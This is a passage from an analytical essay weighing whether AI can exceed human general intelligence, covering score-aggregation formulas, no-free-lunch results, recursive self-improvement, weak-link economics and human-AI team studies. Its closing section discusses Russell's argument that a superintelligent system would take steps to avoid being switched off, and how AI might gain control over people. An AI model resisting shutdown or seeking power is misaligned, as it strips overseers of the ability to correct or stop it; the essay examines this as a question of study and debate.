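Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, and the exponent $p$ determines how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and with $p = -1$ the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. In this example, the system scores higher than the person when $p$ is above about −0.32.

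The right exponent depends on how the abilities are used, not on any fact about intelligence in general. Adding the scores makes sense when the abilities serve separate jobs, so that doing one job badly doesn't spoil the others. When a job needs every ability at once, it makes sense to use the lowest score instead.

Another problem with the stricter rules is that their results depend on where the scale starts. If we add 100 points to every score in the example, the person has 200 everywhere and the system has 250 on nine abilities and 110 on the last. Their abilities haven't changed, and the system is still 90 points behind on one ability and 50 ahead on each of the others. But the harmonic mean now puts the system ahead, at about 222 to the person's 200. The gap between their arithmetic means is still 36 points. A harmonic or geometric mean only makes sense if a score of zero means none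 of the ability, and most mental tests have no such zero.

### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati applied this family of means to the AGI Score, the average of ten abilities that gave GPT-5 a little under 60%. He objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. He argues that human abilities depend on each other, as when reasoning relies on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. His measure calculates the generalized mean for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and then averages the results:

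$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \; dp$$

A model with equal scores on all ten abilities would lose nothing under this measure. GPT-4 and GPT-5 lose most of their scores:

| | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -0.5$ | $p = -1$ | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories causes most of the fall. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, and a harmonic mean requires dividing by each score, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His figure of 16 for GPT-5 corresponds to a replacement of about 0.0001%, and a replacement of 1% would have given about 39. Nobody could measure a person's or a machine's memory precisely enough to tell 0.0001% from 1%.

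The measure also changes sharply when a model improves at its worst ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. He wants this because he thinks fixing the worst gap does the most for a system's generality. Because the measure is so sensitive to the worst ability, a low score may reflect one missing ability rather than a general weakness.

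Fourati then applied his method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67. That score isn't comparable to GPT-5's 24. His method took only 5 points off Gemini's plain average of about 72, because Gemini's lowest score was 23% and none of the benchmarks tested whether the model could remember anything the next day. Fourati warns that any such total covers only the abilities tested.

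He supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which versions of the model scored 10% to 18%. This is weak evidence because those percentages depend on how hard the puzzles are, and someone could easily find a harder or easier set that matches a different number.

Henry Molaison, a patient who could form almost no new memories, is a useful test of both rules. Any strict mean would put him near zero, below people who struggled with every task he found easy, which seems wrong given his IQ of 112. But a plain average over many abilities would not suggest that he needed care for the rest of his life, as he did. The plain average better describes what he could do when someone gave him a problem, while a strict mean better describes whether he could live alone.

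### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such rule could be the correct one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the broader the range of goals and environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no natural way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. If one formula rates a system at 3.56, they argue, another equally plausible formula will give a very different result.

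They share this view with Kelly but don't conclude that machines can't have outstanding general intelligence. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make. A strange intelligence could achieve a very broad range of goals and still fail at something that looks trivial to us.

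Researchers can change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an image-recognition program mistakes the object in it for something completely different. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these changes contained real patterns that help to identify objects but that people can't see. They trained a new network only on altered images, labelled with the wrong answers that the alterations were meant to produce, and it still did well on ordinary photographs. Their explanation differs from that of some critics, who took the mistakes as proof that the programs had never learned what the objects were.

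Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions. We still see two equal lines as unequal after measuring them, and nobody takes this as evidence that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on one task doesn't refute a claim about a system's general intelligence, and that an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't establish it. This seems right for isolated failures, but failing at many unrelated tasks would count against a system's general intelligence, because its range of goals would then be narrow.

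They also predict that people will keep some advantages as long as human and artificial minds work differently. If so, Kelly is right at least that machines will never achieve dominance.

Their argument about formulas goes too far, however, if it means that no overall comparison is possible without dominance. Formulas can disagree about a system's exact score and still agree about who is ahead. Take the system with nine scores of 150 and one of 10, and suppose we add up the scores with weights that total 1. If the weak ability has weight $w$, the system beats the person's 100 whenever

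$$150(1-w) + 10w > 100$$

which is true for any $w$ below about 0.36. Somebody who gives that one ability a tenth, a fifth or a third of the total will reach the same verdict. A person who thinks that the abilities shouldn't be added at all can still disagree, so the verdict isn't beyond dispute. But it isn't arbitrary either, and the disagreement gets narrower as the system's lead grows and its gaps shrink.

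### A measure for every possible mind

Legg and Hutter wanted a way to compare people, dogs, robots and programs that didn't depend on human choices about what matters. They knew such a measure could easily go wrong. If we judged animals by how many offspring they produce, they remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Their measure, whose formula appeared near the start, gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe.

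Every extra bit in the program halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts for about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program. This builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose chess takes 1,000 bits and Go takes 1,010 in one language, and the lengths are swapped in another. In the first language, perfect play at chess adds 1,024 times as much to an agent's score as equally good play at Go, and in the second the ratio is reversed. If two agents differ only in that one plays perfect chess and the other perfect Go, which one scores higher depends on the language, which the formula doesn't specify.

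These differences are limited, because a program can always translate one language into the other. But a translator only 100 bits long could still change a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, a 31-digit number. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that the choice of language makes this measure entirely subjective.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) return to the problem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They accept that "simplicity" can stand for almost any preference, because for any set of preferences, some code gives the shortest descriptions to whatever one prefers. They suggest measuring how accessible a piece of information is from a particular standpoint. For example, the words "text of Hamlet" specify the whole play to somebody who has memorised *Hamlet*, but somebody who has never come across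 it needs every line. Their proposal concerns prediction rather than intelligence tests, but if the same idea applied to the universal measure, the measure would rank agents from a standpoint that somebody has to choose. This is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel say about human-made scales.

### What "no free lunch" rules out

Kelly's claim about trade-offs resembles a group of mathematical results called the no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version by counting. Suppose a rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. We see that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and we want to know what it turns 0 into.

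The rule could turn each of the 16 numbers we haven't seen into any of 19 numbers, so $19^{16}$ rules fit what we have seen. Of these, $19^{15}$ turn 0 into 0, another $19^{15}$ turn 0 into 1, and so on. Most people would guess that 0 stays 0, because they assume the rule leaves every number unchanged. If all the rules are equally likely, that guess has a 1 in 19 chance of being right, like any other. More examples would not help us guess the numbers still missing.

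Learning how to learn doesn't solve this problem, because the kinds of rules that have turned up so far might not keep turning up either. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary creatures that each compute a rule chosen at random. On each of three days, only creatures that leave that day's number unchanged survive. The survivors have a perfect record, but only about a nineteenth of them survive the fourth day, when the number is new. Evolution can only produce good learners if some rules are more common than others in the starting population. In real chemistry, simple rules do seem to be more common, since simple molecular machines form more easily.

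*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no system can be good at every task a computer could perform. A finite amount of energy shared among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This is a reasonable objection to a very strong idea of generality, but for two reasons, the theorems don't show that machines can't surpass people.

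The no-free-lunch theorems average over every possible rule, and almost all of these are tables of numbers with no pattern, which nobody can learn or wants to. The tasks people care about are a tiny, highly structured selection, and within it one learner can be better than another at everything. The theorems apply to people as well as machines, and people can do mathematics, write letters and cook dinner, so the theorems don't rule out a mind with that range of abilities.

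Kelly's engineering trade-off is more realistic, but it applies to designs with equal resources. A machine with 100 times the computing power of a brain could divide it equally among ten abilities and still have ten times the power of a whole brain for each. Computing power isn't the same as ability, so this doesn't prove that the machine would outperform a person. But a machine that is worse than the best specialised program at each task could still be better than a person at all of them, just as an ordinary car is slower than a racing car but faster than a runner.

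### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun denied that human intelligence is general, and Hassabis said LeCun was wrong.

LeCun set out his case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, which he wrote with three other researchers. They argue that human intelligence seems general to us because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, but writing a program that plays much better isn't especially difficult. They conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good at it only by human standards. We are excellent at learning the kinds of task that mattered for our ancestors' survival, but we can't learn many others to a high level.

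Hassabis, with support from Elon Musk, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. He considers the brain general because it could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

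A rough calculation supports LeCun on this point. There are $2^{100}$ possible images made of 100 black or white dots, so there are $2^{2^{100}}$ ways to sort them into two groups. A brain has perhaps $10^{15}$ connections, and if each can store 10 bits, the brain can be in at most $2^{10^{16}}$ states. Since $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$, almost none of the ways to sort the images correspond to any state of a brain. But almost all of those ways are as patternless as the rules in the no-free-lunch example, so being unable to represent them is less of a handicap than it sounds.

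The two men therefore disagree partly about what "general" means. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn in principle, and LeCun about what it can learn in a lifetime. Neither view supports the argument that AI can't surpass human intelligence. If LeCun is right, the human level is just the level one specialised animal happened to reach. His aim for AI is to exceed it. If Hassabis is right, brains show that a physical system can be general, so a machine might be general too.

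Hassabis and LeCun also disagreed widely by May 2026 about how close machines had come to human intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years. LeCun suggested that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without having trained for them. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, took a position in between. He said he would probably have called the current models AGI seven years earlier, but that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

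GPT-6 Astra's later scores on games it had to work out for itself are a partial answer to LeCun's criticism, although its training may well have included other puzzles and games. If OpenAI's October manuscripts prove correct, they are a good answer to Vinyals's point about breakthroughs, at least in mathematics. They don't address his point about learning from experience, which concerns the same gap in long-term learning that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

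### An explosion without a single scale

I. J. Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would design even better machines seems to need exactly what Kelly denies, a single scale on which each machine is higher than the last. Chalmers shows how to restate it without one. His version requires only two abilities, which he calls G and H. (This G is not the general factor g in human test scores.)

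G is any ability that improves the making of systems with more of the same ability. Programming is his example, because a better programmer may be able to write a program that is better still at programming. H is an ability that we care about for other reasons, such as scientific reasoning, and that rises when G rises enough. The argument then goes as follows:

1. People can build a system with more G than they have themselves. Let $\delta$ be the ratio of its G to ours, so $\delta$ is greater than 1.
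2. A system's ability to build systems with G rises at least in proportion to its own G. So the first system can build a second with at least $\delta$ times as much again.
3. After $n$ generations, G has reached at least $\delta^n$ times the human level.
4. H rises along with it, unless something stops the process.

If each generation is 10% better than the last, G will be 100 times the human level after 49 generations. In this argument, the machines don't need to be good at anything else, so G would still grow even if they lacked social skills, a body and any sense of humour.

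The second step is the most doubtful. Perhaps a system 10% better can build one only 5% better than itself, which can build one only 2.5% better, and so on. Then the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he suspects they won't be this severe, because small differences between people seem to lead to large differences in what they can design. He compares Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing comparable.

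Intelligence might also have a ceiling. Kelly asks why humans couldn't already be at it, since every physical quantity has a limit as far as we know. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit so recently. As with the time horizon, whether G "explodes" can depend on the choice of scale. This is a reason to look at what the systems can do, such as which scientific problems they solve.

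The connection between G and H could also fail, because better programming might bring little improvement in politics or medicine. Chalmers answers that G and H don't have to be in the same system. A brilliant programmer with no talent for medicine might still write an excellent medical program, so he expects G to be more closely tied to the ability to create systems with H than to H itself. But the programmer would still need some way to tell when the medical program is right, just as the developers of today's models do.

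Finally, people or machines might choose not to continue, or a war or an energy shortage might stop them. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely reason an explosion wouldn't happen.

### AI systems that help to build AI

AI systems already contribute to work on AI, so part of this argument can be observed. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that score well on an automatic test. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened that training by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore helped to produce the next version of Gemini, one of its own parts. However, shortening training by 1% does not increase G, and people chose the calculation and wrote the test.

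How well AI systems do at such work compared with human experts has depended on the time allowed. In 2024, METR gave language-model agents and human experts seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a training program run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high. The agents tried many ideas quickly but gained less than the experts from extra time.

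Models have since become much better at long tasks, as METR's later time horizons show, though most of those tasks involve software. The 2024 result therefore can't be used to judge how people and machines compare now. Vinyals also described the models of May 2026 as strong at code and mathematics. If G is programming ability, as Chalmers suggested it might be, then G has clearly been rising.

A rise in G doesn't by itself show that G is amplifying itself, because over the same years companies also spent far more on chips and data and employed more researchers, which would have improved the models even if AI had contributed nothing. Testing the second step of Chalmers's argument would require holding these factors constant and checking whether each model's contribution to its successor grows in proportion to its own ability. An increase in the code that models write doesn't settle this, because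 code is only part of research. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the model's research ideas turned out to be worse than they had sounded, and a system that designs its own successor would have to detect such weaknesses itself.

A system can help to improve AI without first matching people on every dimension. AlphaEvolve did so without a body or any social skills. The evidence does not show how fast AI would improve this way, or whether it would keep improving without people.

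## How far do missing abilities hold a capable system back?

AlphaEvolve's gaps didn't matter because its work didn't require the abilities it lacked. Other jobs require several abilities at once, and then a single gap can spoil the whole result. Suppose a job has ten steps that all have to succeed, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. A machine that does nine steps with 99% reliability and the tenth with 30% will complete the job about 27% of the time:

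$$0.99^9 \times 0.30 \approx 0.27$$

If a person who is 95% reliable takes over the tenth step, the figure rises from 27% to about 87%. Making the machine perfect at the nine steps it already does well would raise the figure only to 30%.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), models production as a series of steps carried out by workers. It is named after the rubber seals that failed in cold weather in 1986 and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Each worker's quality is the share of the product's value expected to survive that worker's step, and output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together. In this model, a restaurant can't make up for a mediocre chef by hiring a second mediocre one.

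A missing skill therefore holds a system back more when the system does the other steps well. With nine steps at 99%, raising the tenth from 30% to 95% adds 59 percentage points to the success rate. If the nine steps each worked only half the time, the same improvement would add about a tenth of a point. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this reasoning to wages in *O-Ring Automation* and conclude that automating some of a worker's tasks can raise the worker's income, because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

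Kremer's model allows only one attempt at each step. If mistakes are harmless and easy to detect, a machine can try again, and one that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time. A 30% success rate would be disastrous in surgery, but it might hardly matter when writing a program that has a reliable automatic test.

Slow steps limit a job in a similar way. If nine tenths of the work becomes 100 times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes about nine times faster:

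$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/100} \approx 9.2$$

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much the slow part of a job limits its overall speed. If nine tenths of a job runs 100 times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job is about nine times faster. Cutting the time for the nine tenths to zero would raise that only to ten times. Doubling the speed of the slow tenth instead would raise it to about 17 times.

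### Weak links in the economy

Economists call such steps weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Total output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that it is less than 1. In that case, even an infinite amount of every task except one leaves total output no larger than the amount of the remaining task.

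The result depends heavily on $\sigma$. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share $s$ of the economy become free and unlimited and nothing else changes. The formula then implies that output is multiplied by

$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with $\sigma = 0.5$, infinite software would raise output by about 2%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives 19% if $\sigma$ is 0.2, but output would double if $\sigma$ were 0.5. The small gain therefore depends as much on how poorly tasks substitute for each other as on AI itself.

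Jones and Tonetti also used their model to estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even though their machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did. If this is right, most of the benefit of automation came from machines taking on new tasks. However, Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

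They consider two cases for the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from its long-run average of about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Someone can therefore accept the theory of weak links and still expect very fast growth.

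Weak links don't protect people from harm in the same way. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that they may even make the risks arrive sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. Building a working bank requires getting thousands of things right, but someone with an AI that is superhuman at software might do great damage to a bank through a single flaw in its computers.

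### Thinking and experiments

Kevin Kelly applies the weak-link argument to science. In The Technium, he calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading the literature and thinking. Researchers have to run experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. Physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

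Kelly accepts that simulations can help researchers choose the most promising experiments. But he argues that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that researchers have to check it against reality, which takes time. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

The usual reply is that researchers rarely need a complete simulation, and that a more intelligent experimenter would need fewer experiments. AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold often produces a good prediction within minutes or hours. Experiments were essential to AlphaFold because it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out, but biologists no longer need a new experiment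 for every protein.

Choosing experiments well can also save a lot of time. Ten yes-or-no tests can in principle distinguish between 1,024 hypotheses if each test rules out half of those that remain. If each test rules out only one hypothesis, it might take 1,023 tests.

Some delays would remain. If developing a drug takes ten years, and researchers wait for five of those years to see whether patients stay healthy, instant thinking could at most halve the time. Kelly is right about such cases. He expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, but rejects the idea that a superintelligence would solve our major problems almost at once. Slow experiments, which hold back human scientists too, limit how much a more intelligent machine could achieve in a year, but they give no reason to think that the machine couldn't be more intelligent than the scientists.

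### More code, few extra releases

Software development provides some of the best evidence of bottlenecks, because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They looked at three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that carry out tasks on their own. They compared each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

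These are the estimated effects of using all three kinds of tool:

| Stage of work | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the release figure excludes autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

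The developers chose when to start using AI, and people may adopt new tools when they are about to do more work anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. After developers adopted Docker, their commits rose by a lasting 23%, though Docker itself may have caused part of that rise. A bias of that size could explain only a small part of the 180%.

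Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. In their model, the results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages. But some of the lost gains may be unrelated to abilities that AI lacks. The number of new apps grew in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Perhaps the additional apps were bad, or perhaps people didn't have time for more apps, which would be a problem even for a perfect programmer.

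This kind of bottleneck can also disappear suddenly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps, where AI can take over several neighbouring ones as a chain. If AI can do steps one and three but not two, a person has to do step two. Once AI can do that step as well, it can do all three without interruption, so a small improvement in ability can produce a large gain in productivity.

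### Ways to fill a gap

A tool is often the simplest way to fill a gap. A language model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write and run a short program to do the calculation. This works only if a suitable tool exists and the model uses it at the right time. A model that is overconfident about its arithmetic may never run the program, so poor self-knowledge can make other gaps harder to fill.

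Another machine can also supply the missing skill or check the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to review research on how people and AI work together. One agent screened 15,495 titles and abstracts, another assessed the 2,403 papers that remained, and a third extracted results from the 420 that qualified. Another agent, built on a different family of models, checked samples of the work, and its judgments mostly matched theirs.

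Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this agreement doesn't prove the work is accurate, because different families of models may make the same mistakes. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a checker independently misses a tenth of those errors, 1% of the answers are wrong and undetected. That rises to 5.5% if the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, because it then misses all of that half and a tenth of the rest. A second model helps least with abilities that all current models lack, such as learning a skill over months.

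A person can supply abilities that no machine has yet. In the ten-step job, the success rate rose from 27% to 87% only because the person did the tenth step and left the other nine to the machine. In practice, people often have to decide for themselves when to rely on the machine.

### Does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together.

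They expressed the differences as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean score of the team} - \text{mean score of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

On average, teams of humans and AI did better than humans alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g$ = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Here $g$ is the difference in performance measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores are spread.

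There was a large difference between cases where the person was stronger and cases where the AI was. When people were better alone, adding AI produced a team that beat both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$). Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
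| Identify fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classify pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the person or the AI, or both, would be right about 88% of the time on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. A team that always knew which one to trust could reach those scores. The bird teams came close, but the hotel teams scored lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

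The type of task also mattered. Teams showed a loss in performance on tasks where they chose between fixed options ($g = -0.27$). They seemed to show a gain on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image ($g = 0.19$), but there were too few of these results to rule out chance.

People sometimes trust the AI too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally about 80%, but fell to 20–45% when the suggestion was wrong. More experienced radiologists did better but were also misled. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people can become less vigilant after seeing many accurate answers, and may then fail to step in when the AI is given an unfamiliar case. People can also trust the AI too little or fail to give it the information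 it needs, as in the Oxford study where people using medical chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone.

Later research has mostly confirmed the main result. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the earlier one. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents did most of the work for the review, and the authors checked only small samples of it by hand.

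In the 2026 review, teams of people and AI did better when they divided the work. This fits the ten-step calculation, but the studies differed in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance.

People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that few let participants learn from experience. Teams tended to do better when people found out afterwards whether their answers were right. AI explanations were associated with better teamwork when people got this feedback and with worse teamwork when they didn't. Without feedback, people have no good way to learn which convincing explanations to distrust.

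The 2024 review included only experiments on tasks that the people and the AI could each attempt alone. This left out jobs that neither could finish without the other, where a missing ability matters most, so none of these results shows that people are useless for filling gaps. The reviews do show that adding a person who is worse at the task and giving them the final say often makes the result worse.

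### Human and computer chess teams

Chess shows how the value of a human partner can change as machines improve. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The following year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer during the games. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out much of his advantage in calculating moves.

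For some years, people and computers together played chess better than either alone. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any combination of players and machines. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were skilled at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at choosing when the programs suggested different moves.

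Chess programs have since become so strong that a person can add very little during a normal game. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all top games now end in draws. This leaves people little opportunity to show an advantage, but it doesn't prove that they contribute nothing, since perfect play by both sides may lead to a draw anyway.

A rough calculation shows how a human partner who improves a program's play can make it worse once the program gets stronger. Suppose the program chooses a bad move in 10% of difficult positions. The person corrects a quarter of these moves but also replaces 1% of the good moves with bad ones. The person then prevents bad moves in 2.5% of positions and causes them in 0.9%, so the team does better than the program alone. Now suppose the program improves until it chooses a bad move in only 1% of these positions,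 while the person corrects and replaces moves at the same rates. The person then prevents bad moves in 0.25% of positions and causes them in 0.99%, so the program would do better alone.

Chess programs reached this point without gaining any abilities outside chess. They still can't hold a conversation or pick up a pawn, but choosing a move requires neither. When a job does require an ability outside AI's range, a human partner can remain valuable as long as AI lacks that ability, even if it outperforms the person at everything else.

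## Do the skills that AI lacks keep humans in control?

A person can be indispensable to an organisation without being in charge of it. A hospital can't run without anaesthetists, but they don't usually set its budget. So even if AI systems still need people for some steps of a job, those people might not control the systems. Step 6 of the argument therefore needs its extra premise, that control depends on the skills AI lacks.

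That premise is most plausible for skills that a long plan requires. A system that forgets last week's work would struggle to outmanoeuvre a government for several years, and one that can't detect its own mistakes would probably make one that people notice. Today's systems do have gaps in long-term memory and in learning on the job. It is much less clear why control would depend on creativity or self-awareness, which Mueller and Massaron say machines cannot achieve at all.

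### Chimpanzees and people

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses chimpanzees to answer Kelly's case against a single scale of intelligence. He writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. This hasn't given them any power over us, and he says that they and many other species survive "only because we deign to allow it".

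The claim about memory comes from an experiment in Japan, described in Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). The researchers taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the memory test, five numerals appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A random guess would be right once in 120 attempts.

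The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students got worse as the time got shorter, but a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, did about equally well at all three times and clearly beat the students at the two shorter ones. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average, so the result depended on one animal.

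Ayumu also had much more practice. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, and both matched his accuracy of about 79% at the shortest display time. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students who did substantially better than he had. The samples are tiny, but one trained person is enough to show that people can reach Ayumu's level. The original claim had spread widely by then. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins corrects a blog post in which he had repeated it.

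A broader review, *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021), supports this. It concludes that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with about seven for human adults. Read first inferred the figure for chimpanzees from how they crack nuts, so it is less direct than a score on a memory test.

Russell's example is therefore probably wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Squirrels are better than us at remembering where they buried acorns, but we still decide what happens to the forest. Having an ability that another mind lacks doesn't guarantee control over that mind.

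This doesn't show that AI would treat us as we treat chimpanzees, or that it could. Humans have forms of control over AI that chimpanzees never had over us. We build AI models and own their power supply, and developers copy a model, test it in a thousand situations and decide which version to keep.

Intelligence alone didn't give people power over chimpanzees. For most of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people could not have wiped out the chimpanzees, and an unarmed person would still lose a fight with one. Our power came from farming, weapons and large organisations, which took thousands of years to develop. A machine more intelligent than any person would not automatically have comparable sources of power, but it wouldn't start from nothing, because people already give AI systems access to their computers and knowledge.

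Russell says the most common reply he hears from AI researchers is that we can always switch the machine off. He answers that a superintelligent system would have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it. It wouldn't need a wish to live to do so, because it can't achieve any other objective once it is off. He compares relying on the off switch to beating AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

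His answer assumes that the system is already better than people at controlling whether it is switched off. A system that lacks some abilities might work out why it should avoid being switched off but be unable to prevent it. Whether people can stop it would then depend on which abilities it has and what equipment it can operate.

### Abilities that could give a system power

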